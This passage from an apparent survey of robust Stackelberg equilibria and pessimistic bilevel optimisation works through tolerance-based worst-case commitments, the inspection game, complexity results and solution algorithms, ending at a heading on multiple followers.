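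The leader wants to play b and have the follower choose the second reply, which gives the leader 1. Against b, the first reply gives the follower exactly δ less than its best reply, so it doesn't count as near-best and b secures 1. If replies exactly δ below the best also counted, b would secure only 0. The leader could then exclude the first reply by playing a with a small probability ξ, which would increase the follower's loss from that reply to δ + ξ(1 − δ). The leader would get 1 − ξ. Reducing ξ would always improve this payoff, but at ξ = 0 it would drop to 0, so there would be no best commitment.

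Under the strict rule, some commitment always attains the supremum of the robust scores. There is a sequence of commitments whose robust scores rise to the supremum, and a subsequence of it converges to some commitment x. Any reply that is near-best against x is also near-best against every commitment close enough to x, so the robust scores late in the subsequence already take that reply into account. The leader's payoff at x from any such reply therefore can't be below the supremum, so x attains it.

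An earlier optimisation programme by James Pita and co-authors (2010) could either count a reply as near-best or not when it gave the follower exactly δ less than the best reply. Gan and colleagues point out that the follower in that model breaks ties against the leader inside the near-best set but in the leader's favour at its edge.

### What protection costs

The cost of protection depends on how strongly the leader can make the follower prefer the reply the leader wants. The inducibility gap Δ is the smallest margin of any reply:

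Define a reply's margin at a given commitment as the follower's payoff from that reply minus its best payoff from any other reply to the same commitment. Each reply has a largest margin over all the leader's commitments, and Δ is the smallest of these largest margins.

Gan and colleagues' verbal definition of Δ lets the leader use a different commitment for each reply, but the formula printed below it takes the maximum and minimum in the opposite order. The formula requires one commitment against which every reply beats all the others, so it can never give a positive number. For the inspection game it gives 0, while the definition gives 1, the margin of cheating.

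Their main bound applies when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ:

R(δ) ≥ H − δ/Δ.

The proof uses the same kind of mixture as stepping off a tie.

1. Let x\* be an optimistic commitment and y\* the reply that gives the leader H there. By the definition of Δ, some commitment x′ makes y\* beat every other reply by at least Δ.
2. Let the leader put weight 1 − δ/Δ on x\* and weight δ/Δ on x′.
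3. At x\*, y\* is at least as good for the follower as any other reply. At the mixture, y\* therefore beats every other reply by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, which makes it the only near-best reply.
4. The leader gets (1 − δ/Δ) × H from x\* and at least 0 from x′. Since H is at most 1, the total is at least H − δ/Δ.

To apply the bound to the inspection game, we shift both players' payoffs and divide them by 10 so that they run from 0 to 1. Then Δ is 0.1, the tolerance of 0.5 becomes 0.05, and the bound allows the leader to lose up to 0.5. The inspector's value actually falls by 0.005, from 0.99 to 0.985.

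The bound is a hundred times too large here for two reasons. Δ is the margin of cheating, which the inspector doesn't want to induce, while complying has a margin of 0.9. The bound also assumes that the leader might get nothing at x′, but an inspector who always inspects a complying inspectee still gets 0.9. A sharper version of the argument uses the margin of the desired reply:

loss ≤ (δ / margin of y\*) × [u(x\*, y\*) − u(x′, y\*)].

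For the inspector this is (0.05/0.9) × (0.99 − 0.9) = 0.005, which equals the actual loss. The sharper version also applies when Δ is zero or negative because of some other reply, as long as δ doesn't exceed the margin of y\*.

### How the value changes as the tolerance grows

A larger tolerance δ can only add near-best replies, so R(δ) never rises as δ grows. R(δ) is at most H and at least the maximin value, which it reaches once δ is large enough that every reply counts as near-best.

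As δ shrinks to zero, R(δ) tends to L, by the argument Lignola and Morgan used for widened reply sets. Gan and colleagues show that this limit equals H if Δ is positive. If Δ is zero, L can be below H.

While the tolerance is below Δ, the leader's value can't drop suddenly. Raising the tolerance from δ to δ′ lowers the value by at most (δ′ − δ)/(Δ − δ), again for payoffs between 0 and 1. The bound holds because the leader can move part of the way from the old robust commitment towards one that strongly favours the follower's best reply. The follower then loses at least δ′, rather than at least δ, by choosing any excluded reply, so no new reply becomes near-best. The bound also helps a leader who has to estimate payoffs from samples, because small errors in the tolerance have limited effects.

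Above Δ, sudden drops are possible. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, each player has five actions, and both get 0 unless they choose the same number. With one choice of payoffs, matching gives:

| Number chosen by both | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The leader secures a value of 1 by playing number 1 if the tolerance δ is at most 0.01, which is also Δ. If δ is slightly higher, the follower may choose any reply to number 1, so the leader has to switch to number 2 and the value drops to 0.8. It drops to 0.6 when δ passes 0.02, to 0.4 when δ passes 0.03, and to 0.2 when δ passes 0.04. When δ is above 1, the leader can secure only the maximin value of about 0.09.

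R(δ) doesn't have to drop suddenly at δ = Δ. In the original units of the inspection game, Δ is 1, but R(δ) falls steadily as −0.1 − δ/10 until δ reaches 9, the margin of complying. Beyond that, no inspection rate rules out cheating, and the value drops from −1 to −6.

The leader can also sometimes guard against mistakes up to a certain size without lowering its payoff. If the follower's best reply to the optimistic commitment beats the others by 0.3, then R(δ) equals H for every δ up to 0.3. Pure and stable commitments often have such a margin, but mixed ones generally don't, because they tend to leave the follower with tied best replies.

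### Why the optimistic and maximin plans are poor substitutes

A leader might hope to avoid the extra calculation by using the optimistic plan or the maximin plan. Gan and colleagues give a game in which both fall short of the robust value by 1/4, for any δ up to 1/2:

| | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| b | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
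| c | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |

An optimistic leader plays a and hopes for 1, but gets 1/4 if the follower chooses the second reply. A maximin leader plays c and gets 1/4 from any reply. The robust leader plays b and gets 1/2 from either reply the follower might choose.

This game doesn't show that small mistakes matter, however. The first two replies always pay the follower the same, so an ordinary pessimistic leader who considers only exact ties would also choose b. The inspection game is better evidence. With δ = 0.5, the plans compare as follows:

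| Plan | Inspection rate | Inspector's robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.10 | −9.60 |
| Just off the tie | 0.11 | −9.56 |
| Robust | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Maximin | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The maximin plan does fairly well here because the inspectee would lose 9 by cheating under constant inspection. But with this plan the inspector loses 0.85 more than necessary.

A robust plan doesn't always leave the follower with one near-best reply. Consider a version of another game in the paper, with δ = 0.2:

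| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

To rule out the second reply, the leader must play action a at least 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the leader with 0.3. Playing b and accepting the tie is better because it secures 0.4. The leader could lose only 0.1 from the tie and would lose more by removing it. Gan and colleagues prove that a leader with only two actions never needs to accept such a difference when δ is below Δ, because some robust commitment gives the leader the same payoff from every near-best reply.

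### Plans that run forever

Computer scientists study the same problem in games that never end, because controllers and other reactive programs interact with their surroundings indefinitely. The players move a token along the edges of a graph, and at each vertex one of them chooses the next edge. Every edge has a weight for each player, and each player's payoff is the long-run average of that player's weights along the token's path.

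Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin analyse the pessimistic rule in these games in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games* (2020). They want a program to work for every rational way of using it, not just the one its designer would prefer. Their *adversarial Stackelberg value* corresponds to L, and their *cooperative Stackelberg value* to H.

In these games the follower may have no best reply. In one example, the follower can repeat an action any number of times before moving on, and the leader has committed to a plan under which each extra repetition slightly raises the follower's payoff, so no reply is best. The follower can still get as close as it likes to the upper limit of its payoff. Filiot and colleagues therefore score such a plan by the near-best reply that is worst for the leader, and let the tolerance shrink to zero. If the leader's plan needs only a finite memory, the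 follower has a best reply, and the definition reduces to the usual worst-case score.

As in the inspection game, the leader may be unable to achieve the adversarial value. In another example, the follower can leave a loop, which gives the follower 1 and the leader 0. To keep the follower in the loop, the leader has to give it slightly more than 1, which leaves the leader with slightly less than 1. The adversarial value is 1, but no plan achieves it.

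*Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) shows that a plan can reach this value, leave no tie and still be fragile. In its example, the leader chooses between left and right. After left, the follower can enter a loop that gives both players 10, or one that gives the follower 9 and the leader 0. After right, the follower's best reply gives the leader 8. The follower strictly prefers the first loop, so left is the best worst-case plan. But if the follower overlooks losses slightly greater than 1, it may choose the second loop and leave the leader with 0.

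Errors in the model can cause the same loss. If the follower's true payoffs are 9.45 from the first loop and 9.55 from the second, a follower who makes no mistake will choose the second. Neither payoff differs from the model by more than 0.55, yet the leader's payoff falls from 10 to 0. Balachander and colleagues prove by construction that for any loss, however large, there is a game in which a small error in the weights or a small mistake by the follower makes the leader lose more than that.

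The fragility arises because two replies can be almost equally good for the follower while one is far worse for the leader. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, since the leader gains whatever the follower loses by mistake. If all the weights are off by less than η, a plan that guarantees c in a zero-sum model still guarantees more than c − η.

Their remedy is again to score each plan against near-best replies. With a tolerance of 1.2, going left scores 0 and going right scores 8, so the leader goes right. The same remedy covers errors in the weights:

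- Suppose every weight is off by less than η, and the follower may overlook losses below δ in the true game.
- An error of η can make the model's best reply worse by η and another reply better by η. Any reply the follower might choose in the true game therefore costs it less than 2η + δ in the model.
- A plan that secures more than c in the model against a tolerance of 2η + δ secures more than c − η in the true game. The leader loses up to η because the leader's own weights may also be wrong.

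In the example, an error below 0.6 in each weight calls for a tolerance of 1.2 even if the follower makes no mistakes.

For any fixed positive tolerance, some plan reaches the best robust value, just as a δ-RSE always exists in a finite game, but it may need infinite memory. A finite-memory plan can get as close to that value as desired, which is enough for a working program. Balachander and colleagues leave open how these results change when players discount future payoffs.

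### When the follower spreads its mistakes

Protection against errors in the model doesn't guarantee protection against mistakes by the follower. Balachander and colleagues prove this with a game in which only the follower makes choices. For example, one loop might give the follower 2 and the leader 100, while another gives both nothing. Errors below 1 in each weight can't change which loop the follower prefers. But a follower who accepts an average loss of 0.2 can spend almost a tenth of its time in the second loop, which lowers the leader's average payoff by almost 10.

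A follower who occasionally makes a serious mistake loses little on average. A similar problem affects the δ-RSE in one-shot games. Gan and colleagues consider only replies in which the follower picks a single action. This restriction makes no difference for exact best replies, because a mixture is a best reply only if every action in it is. But a mixture with a small average loss can include actions that are not near-best.

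At an inspection rate of 0.15, an inspectee who cheats 99 per cent of the time loses 0.495 on average, which is below the limit of 0.5 but leaves the inspector with about −9.31. If the tolerance applies to average losses, the inspector's best rate is about 0.79. The inspectee can then cheat at most about 7 per cent of the time, and the inspector secures −1.23 instead of −0.15. The inspector should therefore consider whether inspectees ignore small losses each time they choose, or occasionally make choices that lead to large losses for themselves.

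In general, protection against average losses is more expensive when the tolerance is small. With payoffs between 0 and 1, suppose the leader moves weight t from the optimistic commitment towards x′. This costs at most t and makes the desired reply better than the others by at least tΔ. The follower can then choose other replies with a total probability of at most δ/(tΔ), and the leader loses at most 1 when it does. The leader's total loss is at most

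t + δ/(tΔ).

If δ ≤ Δ, this bound is smallest at t = √(δ/Δ), where it equals 2√(δ/Δ). It is proportional to √δ, whereas the bound for single actions was proportional to δ, so dividing the tolerance δ by 100 divides this bound by only 10.

A square root also appears when the follower chooses from a continuous range, but for a different reason. The follower's payoff is usually almost flat near its best choice, so moving a distance d away lowers that payoff by roughly a constant times d². A follower that tolerates a loss of up to ε can therefore move a distance proportional to √ε.

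In *Stackelberg Risk Preference Design*, Liu and Zhu (2022) analyse a problem of this kind, in which the leader influences how willing a population is to take risks. Under smoothness conditions, they bound the leader's loss by a constant times √ε. They find the same worst-case rate for a pessimistic employer whose contract gives the worker only approximately the right incentives.

Their bound assumes that the follower's loss grows at least as fast as the square of the distance from its best choices. The inspector's problem doesn't meet this condition near the tie, because cheating there is very different from complying but barely lowers the inspectee's payoff. If the condition holds, small mistakes by the follower lower the leader's payoff a little but don't make it collapse.

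### How could a leader choose δ?

One approach is to start from the likely sources of error. Gan and colleagues note that, with bounded payoffs, an error in the follower's view of the payoffs or of the leader's probabilities leads to losses of at most a constant times the error. In the inspection game, misjudging the inspection rate by one percentage point changes the inspectee's estimate of the payoff from cheating by 0.1. For errors in the inspector's model of the inspectee's payoffs, the rule of doubling the error applies. The table shows what each tolerance covers if only one of these errors is present:

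| Tolerance δ | Robust inspection rate | Inspector's value | Covers misjudging the rate by less than | Covers an error in each payoff of less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 1 point | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 5 points | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 20 points | 1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 90 points | 4.5 |

If several errors can occur together, the leader should add up the tolerances they require. The tolerance δ is measured in the follower's payoff units, so the leader can't interpret its value without knowing how those payoffs are scaled.

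A single tolerance can be more cautious than necessary when the leader knows exactly what might be wrong. Suppose the inspector's only doubt is that uninspected cheating might be worth up to 2 to the inspectee instead of 1. Under the general rule, the tolerance is 2 and the inspection rate is 0.30. But even if cheating is worth 2, the tie is at a rate of 2/11 (about 0.182), so any higher rate would be enough. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may seem more conservative than models that specify the cause of error, but respond that the loss from using it disappears as δ shrinks.

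The leader can also start from the lowest payoff it will accept. Balachander and colleagues give a method for computing, from such a target, the largest tolerance at which the leader can still secure more than the target. An inspector who insists on more than −0.5 can allow for any tolerance below 4. This limit shows how much protection the inspector can get while keeping that payoff, but not whether inspectees make mistakes of that size. Liu and Zhu similarly suggest using their bound to choose the tolerance, since it estimates the leader's loss at each level.

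If the leader has some idea of how often followers overlook losses of different sizes, it can weigh the benefits of each choice against the drawbacks. Raising the inspection rate from 0.15 to 0.16 lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.01 when the inspectee complies. It also deters inspectees who would overlook a loss of 0.5 but not one of 0.6, each of whom would otherwise lower the inspector's payoff by an extra 9.25. The increase is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 925 inspectees are of this kind.

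## How hard is it to compute a worst-case plan against one follower?

An inspector who chooses one probability and considers two replies can find a worst-case plan by hand. Larger games need an algorithm, and its running time depends on which replies the leader wants to guard against. In a finite game, it is easy to compute a plan that guards against exact ties, but it can be very hard to compute one that guards against near-best replies.

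A problem is "easy" here if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

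### Exact ties need two linear programmes per reply

A *linear programme* maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints, and computers can solve one in polynomial time. Von Stengel and Zamir's formula for the worst-case value L leads directly to a procedure that uses such programmes. The follower's expected payoff is f(x, y) when the leader commits to x and the follower replies with y.

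1. Group together any replies that give the follower the same payoff against every leader action.
2. For each group G, find the largest margin t by which the leader can make G better for the follower than every other reply. This means maximising t subject to f(x, y) ≥ f(x, z) + t for y in G and every z outside G. Discard the group if t is not positive.
3. For each remaining group, maximise v subject to v ≤ u(x, y) for every y in G, and f(x, y) ≥ f(x, z) for y in G and every z outside G.
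4. The largest v is L.

In every programme, the entries of x must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The inspection game has two groups of one reply each:

| | Comply | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin t | 9, at x = 1 | 1, at x = 0 |
| Limit on v | v ≤ −x | v ≤ −10 + 4x |
| Rates at which the reply is best | x ≥ 1/10 | x ≤ 1/10 |
| Highest v | −0.1, at x = 1/10 | −9.6, at x = 1/10 |

L is therefore −0.1. The commitment from step 3 often leaves the follower indifferent between replies, as it does here, so the leader should mix in a little of the commitment from step 2.

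An optimistic leader needs to solve one linear programme for each possible reply by the follower, a method that Gan and colleagues trace to Conitzer and Sandholm. A pessimistic leader needs to solve at most two per reply.

### A tolerance multiplies the cases

When the follower chooses only among exactly tied best replies, the leader can consider one group of replies at a time, because a small change in the commitment removes the other groups from the best-reply set. This no longer works if the follower may choose any reply that gives it less than δ below its best payoff. The near-best set can then be almost any collection of replies, and the leader's score depends on all of them.

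Gan and colleagues find an exact robust Stackelberg equilibrium by searching every possible near-best set. In a slightly simplified version of their algorithm, the leader takes each set S and each reply b in S, and solves:

- maximise v
- subject to v ≤ u(x, y) for every y in S
- and f(x, b) ≥ f(x, z) + δ for every z outside S.

The last condition ensures that no reply outside S is near-best, so the leader gets at least v. The search also includes the near-best set of the robust commitment, so the largest v is the robust value R(δ).

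For the inspection game with δ = 0.5, there are three sets to try:

| Set S | Allowed inspection rates | Highest v |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.15 or more | −0.15 |
| Cheat | 0.05 or less | −9.80 |
| Both | any | −6.00 |

With n replies, the number of programmes is n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 5,120 for 10 replies and about 16 billion for 30.

A leader with only two actions can avoid most of this work. The near-best set can then change only at probabilities where one reply beats another by exactly δ, and with n replies there are at most n(n − 1) of these. For 30 replies, the leader has to check at most 870 probabilities and the intervals between them.

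The tolerance alone doesn't make the problem hard. If the follower chose the near-best reply that was best for the leader, the leader could solve one linear programme per reply, requiring only that the reply's payoff to the follower be within δ of the best. A pessimistic leader also has to keep every harmful reply out of the near-best set.

### The exact-cover reduction

Gan and colleagues prove that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard even to find a commitment whose robust score is within 1/(2n) of R(δ). They prove this by showing that an algorithm for this task could also solve *exact cover by triples*, the problem of deciding whether k triples from a given list contain each of 3k elements exactly once.

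The leader's actions in the constructed game are the triples. The follower has three kinds of reply:

| Reply | When it is near-best | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reply | Always | 1/k |
| One for each triple | The leader plays that triple with more than a tiny probability | The probability of that triple |
| One for each element | The triples containing that element have a total probability clearly below 1/k | 0 |

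To avoid a payoff of 0, the leader must cover every element with probability about 1/k. Each triple covers three elements, so the average coverage is exactly 1/k, which leaves almost no slack. The leader also wants to avoid playing any triple with a small but noticeable probability, because the follower could then choose the reply for that triple. Ideally, the leader plays k triples with probability 1/k each, which works only if they form an exact cover.

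For example, take six elements and the triples 123, 145, 246 and 356. Every two triples share an element, so there is no exact cover. The leader can cover each element half the time by playing each triple with probability 1/4, but the follower can then limit the leader's payoff to 1/4. If the list also includes 456, the leader can get 1/2 by playing 123 and 456 with probability 1/2 each.

The leader gets 1/k if an exact cover exists and hardly more than 1/(2k) if not, so an algorithm accurate enough to distinguish these values would solve the exact-cover problem.

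The safe reply always gives the follower the highest possible payoff, so the leader can't make any other reply the follower's only best one. The inducibility gap Δ is therefore not positive in these games. When Δ is larger than δ, the leader can compute the mixture that gives the bound R(δ) ≥ H − δ/Δ by solving only a few linear programmes. If Δ is 100 times δ, this mixture comes within 0.01 of the best robust value. Gan and colleagues conclude that the difficult games are those where Δ is small and the leader wants a lot of protection.

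### Approximating the robust plan

Unless P = NP, the hardness result rules out any method whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Gan and colleagues give a slower method, a *quasi-polynomial approximation scheme*. For a fixed ε, its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of the game.

1. The leader lists every commitment whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, where k is about ln(2n)/(2ε²). For any commitment, some member of this grid gives the leader a payoff within ε of the original against every reply.
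2. Around each grid point, the leader considers all commitments that are similar in this sense. The leader's payoff from each reply is nearly constant in this region, so the leader treats it as fixed.
3. The leader sets a target payoff and labels every reply that gives less as bad. For each other reply, a linear programme checks whether some commitment in the region makes that reply best and at least δ better for the follower than every bad one.
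4. A binary search finds the highest achievable target in each region, and the leader keeps the best result.

The search around each grid point is necessary because two commitments can give the leader almost the same payoff from every reply and still differ in which replies are near-best for the follower.

For small games, the scheme is mainly of theoretical interest. With ten actions for each player and ε = 0.1, k is 150 and the grid has about 140 trillion points, whereas the exact search solves only 5,120 linear programmes. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for each fixed ε.

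### Continuous decisions add a third level

In many bilevel programmes, both players choose from a continuous range, so the leader can't check every reply. The players in this literature minimise costs, so let C(x, y) be the leader's cost and c(x, y) the follower's.

Salas gives a small example. The leader chooses any number x, the follower chooses y between 0 and 1, and their costs are

C(x, y) = |x| + y and c(x, y) = −xy.

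The follower chooses 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x is 0. The leader's worst-case cost is therefore |x| for negative x and 1 + x otherwise. It approaches 0 as x rises towards 0 but jumps to 1 at x = 0.

The pessimistic problem nests three optimisations. The follower minimises c, an imagined adversary picks the best reply with the highest C, and the leader chooses x to make that value of C as low as possible. *The Standard Pessimistic Bilevel Problem* (2019) points out that optimistic problems also involve three interrelated optimisations. But under the optimistic rule, x and the best reply are both chosen to minimise C, so the planner can choose them together. Under the pessimistic rule, the leader minimises C while the adversary maximises it, which is why Pujara and Sinha describe the problem as in effect a three-level task.

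If the follower's problem is convex and regular enough, an optimistic planner can replace it with its *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, a set of equations and inequalities that only best replies satisfy. The planner then minimises C over x and y together, which lets it choose among the best replies. In Salas's example this gives x = 0 and y = 0, with C = 0. This is wrong for a pessimistic leader, because the follower could also choose y = 1.

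The planner could add a second set of conditions to describe the best reply that is worst for the leader. But this reply must keep the follower's cost no higher than its minimum, and no reply can satisfy that constraint with room to spare. Standard optimisation theory usually assumes that constraints have some room. In *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, Stein and Zemkoho (2026) explain that the usual regularity conditions therefore fail in these reformulations.

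A *benchmark reply* reduces the three levels to two. The leader chooses x and a benchmark z from the replies available to the follower, and the adversary may choose any reply that is at least as good for the follower as z. The better z is for the follower, the fewer options the adversary has, so the leader has no reason to propose anything but a best reply. In the example, if x is negative, the adversary can choose any y up to z, and the leader sets z to 0. Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, credit Zeng (2020) with using copies of the follower's variables, like z, to solve pessimistic problems with optimistic methods. The tie-breaking rule doesn't matter in the new problem, because the adversary maximises what the leader minimises.

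### Adding replies one at a time

Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2013), in *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization*, developed a method that does not require convexity. It applies to *independent* problems, in which the leader's choice doesn't affect which replies are available to the follower. The method approximates the problem with a small tolerance ε:

1. The leader looks for a decision x, a benchmark reply z and the lowest possible cost ceiling t. For every reply y, either y must cost the follower at least ε more than z, or it must cost the leader at most t.
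2. There are infinitely many replies, so the planner first imposes this requirement only for a short list of them.
3. The planner then searches for an unlisted reply that violates the requirement at the resulting plan.
4. If there is one, the planner adds it to the list and solves the problem again. If there is none, the plan is optimal for the chosen ε.

Stein and Zemkoho show how to write the either-or requirement as one inequality. Each reply gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the planner requires

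λ[c(x, z) − c(x, y) + ε] + (1 − λ)[C(x, y) − t] ≤ 0.

If a weighted average is zero or negative, at least one of its terms must be too, so at least one of the two requirements holds.

The table shows the method applied to Salas's example with ε = 0.01. The list starts with the replies 0 and 1, and each round adds a reply that violates the requirement.

| Reply added | Leader's choice x | Planned cost t | Highest cost from a near-best reply |
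|---|---|---|---|
| (0 and 1 listed) | −0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.125 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.205 |
| 0.0625 | −0.08 | 0.1425 | 0.205 |

The planned cost starts too low because the short list leaves out harmful replies, and it can only rise as the list grows. The true answer always lies between the planned cost and the lowest value so far in the last column. After five rounds, the answer is known to be between 0.1425 and 0.205. The exact answer is 0.2, at x = −0.1, and it gets closer to the worst-case value of 0 as ε is reduced.

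Each round is an optimisation problem that may have many local optima, and the planner needs the global one. The list can also grow long when the follower's reply has many components.

### What the newest methods add

Stein and Zemkoho assume that the follower's problem is convex and that the leader's cost is concave in the follower's reply. The adversary's maximisation then has a *dual*, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the maximisation with its dual leaves two minimisations in a row, which the planner can combine into one. This approach avoids both the list and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, whose complementarity constraints require one of two quantities to be zero.

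For Salas's example, the combined problem simplifies to

minimise |x| + 1 + wx(1 − z), subject to w ≥ 0, 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 and wx ≥ −1.

The new variable w weights the follower's losses. If x is negative, the planner sets z = 0 and w = 1/|x|, which gives an objective value of |x|. If x is zero or positive, the lowest objective value is 1 + x. These values equal the worst-case values in the original problem. As x approaches 0 from below, w has to grow without limit, so the new problem has no optimal solution either.

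Stein and Zemkoho compared their reformulation with two older ones, which use complementarity constraints, on six small problems from the literature. The same general-purpose search found the known solution to all six problems with their reformulation, and to four and three with the older ones. Wiesemann and colleagues' method was applicable to two of the problems and solved both. All six problems are too small to show how the reformulation performs on large ones.

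The new problem is still not convex, because it contains products such as wx. Stein and Zemkoho also prove that a standard second-order test for a strict local optimum always fails for this problem. They therefore recommend algorithms that use only first derivatives, since methods that also use second derivatives may not converge well.

*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) takes this approach with two algorithms, SiPBA and Sto-SiPBA. They replace the worst-case objective with a smooth approximation and update all the variables together, without solving the follower's problem at every step. They generally outperformed existing methods in tests on artificial problems, spam classification and training a model whose predictions are used in later decisions.

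Stein and Zemkoho describe an approximation of this kind, in which the adversary incurs a fixed penalty ρ for each unit by which its reply raises the follower's cost above the benchmark. Without the extra smoothing terms, the leader's approximate cost in Salas's example is |x| + max(0, 1 − ρ|x|) for negative x. With ρ = 100, the leader chooses x = −0.01, at a cost of 0.01. The penalty replaces the jump at 0 with a steep slope that an algorithm can follow.

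The gradient algorithms have weaker guarantees than a global search because they converge to *C-stationary points*, which satisfy a necessary condition for an optimum but may not be optimal. The limit can also be a bad plan, as with viscosity solutions. In the example, the leader's choice tends to x = 0 as ρ grows, and the worst-case cost there is 1. Stein and Zemkoho warn that methods that minimise an approximate worst-case cost can end up at such points, which may be optimal only under the optimistic rule.

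### Is pessimism harder than optimism?

A finite game with exact ties is easy because the leader can examine the replies one by one. A bilevel programme can have exponentially many cases even when every objective and constraint is linear. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP* (2023) gives a simple way to create them. The follower makes y as large as possible subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, so y is the smaller of x and 1 − x. If the leader must keep y at 0, x must be either 0 or 1. With 50 such pairs, the leader faces 2⁵⁰ combinations, and the programme can represent hard yes-or-no puzzles.

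The follower has only one best reply in this construction, so the problem is equally hard under both rules. *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions* (2025) adds that linear bilevel programmes are *strongly* NP-hard, meaning they remain hard even when all their numbers are small. Lagos and Prokopyev note that the optimistic problem remains NP-hard even given an optimal pessimistic solution, and vice versa.

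For linear problems with one follower, deciding whether the leader can keep its cost below a given number is *NP-complete*, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Aussel and colleagues report that the optimistic and pessimistic versions are equally complex with one follower but differ in complexity with two or more. The one-follower versions match partly because researchers have found ways to rewrite pessimistic linear problems as optimistic ones.

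If the follower has to choose whole units, the problem can move up to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" A standard example is a knapsack problem in which the leader removes items to reduce the value the follower can pack. Pessimism about ties doesn't cause the difficulty here either, because the leader loses exactly what the follower gains.

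Salas calls the pessimistic approach more challenging, while Stein and Zemkoho suggest that it need not be. The difficulty depends largely on the shape of the leader's cost. An optimistic planner minimizes this cost over the follower's best replies, which is easier if the cost is convex in the reply. A pessimistic planner maximizes it over the same replies, which is easier if the cost is concave. A linear cost is both convex and concave, so it helps in either case. With a convex cost such as the squared distance from a target, finding the worst best reply can be hard even after the leader has fixed x. With a concave cost, it can likewise be hard to find the best reply that the optimistic planner needs.

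## What changes when several followers reply together?

When several followers observe the leader's commitment, each follower's best choice depends on what the others do, so they play a game among themselves. Researchers usually assume that the followers reach a Nash equilibrium. The set of these equilibria replaces the single follower's set of best replies. A commitment's optimistic score is the leader's payoff in the leader's best equilibrium, and its worst-case score is the leader's payoff in the worst one. The two scores can differ even when no follower is indifferent between its choices.

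*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives a small example in which the leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers get nothing unless they match, and the leader loses whatever the followers gain in total.

| Leader's action | Both followers choose 0 | Both followers choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each; leader −4 | 3 each; leader −6 |
| 1 | 1 each; leader −2 | 100 each; leader −200 |

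Both matches are equilibria whatever the leader does, because a follower who switches alone gets 0. An optimistic leader plays 1 and hopes for −2, but gets −200 if the followers match on 1. A pessimistic leader plays 0 and secures −6.

Randomising doesn't help the leader. If the leader plays 1 with probability p, matching on 0 gives each follower 2 − p and matching on 1 gives each 3 + 97p. Both amounts are always positive, so no commitment rules out either match. As long as each follower picks a single action, H is −2 and L is −6, and small changes to the payoffs barely affect these values. The result that H = L in almost every game therefore doesn't extend to two followers.

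### Why optimism is harder to defend

Li and colleagues think the optimistic rule can be reasonable with one follower. All of that follower's best replies give it the same payoff, so it loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. But several followers may care a great deal about which equilibrium they reach. In the example, after action 1, the leader's preferred equilibrium gives each follower a payoff of 1, while the other equilibrium gives each of them 100.

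This is a good argument against optimism in this game, but it doesn't support pessimism in general. If the followers' preferred equilibrium were also the leader's, the same reasoning would favour the optimistic forecast. Li and colleagues accept that a leader who can predict which equilibrium the followers will choose should plan for that one.

The equilibrium argument for a kind follower also no longer holds. With one follower, it relied on the leader being able to break the tie by changing its commitment slightly. Here no nearby commitment removes the bad equilibrium, so the followers can plan to match on 1 whatever the leader does. The leader's best response to that plan is to play 0 and get −6.

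Stepping off a tie can also fail because the followers' incentives pull in opposite directions. *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* shows this with a game in which one follower picks a row and the other a column. The leader plays the second of two actions with probability ρ. With one choice of numbers, the expected payoffs are:

| Followers' choices | Each follower | Leader |
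|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1 − ρ | 0 |
| Top, right | 1/2 | 40ρ |
| Bottom, left | 2 | 1 + 9ρ |
| Bottom, right | ρ | 0 |

The leader wants top right, but the row follower will stay there only if ρ is at most 1/2, and the column follower only if ρ is at least 1/2. Top right is therefore an equilibrium only at ρ = 1/2, where the leader gets 20. Changing ρ in either direction strengthens one follower's incentive to stay and weakens the other's. Bottom left is an equilibrium at every ρ, and near the optimistic plan of ρ = 1/2 it gives the leader only about 5.5. The best worst-case plan is ρ = 1, which guarantees the leader 10.

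### When moving first hurts the leader

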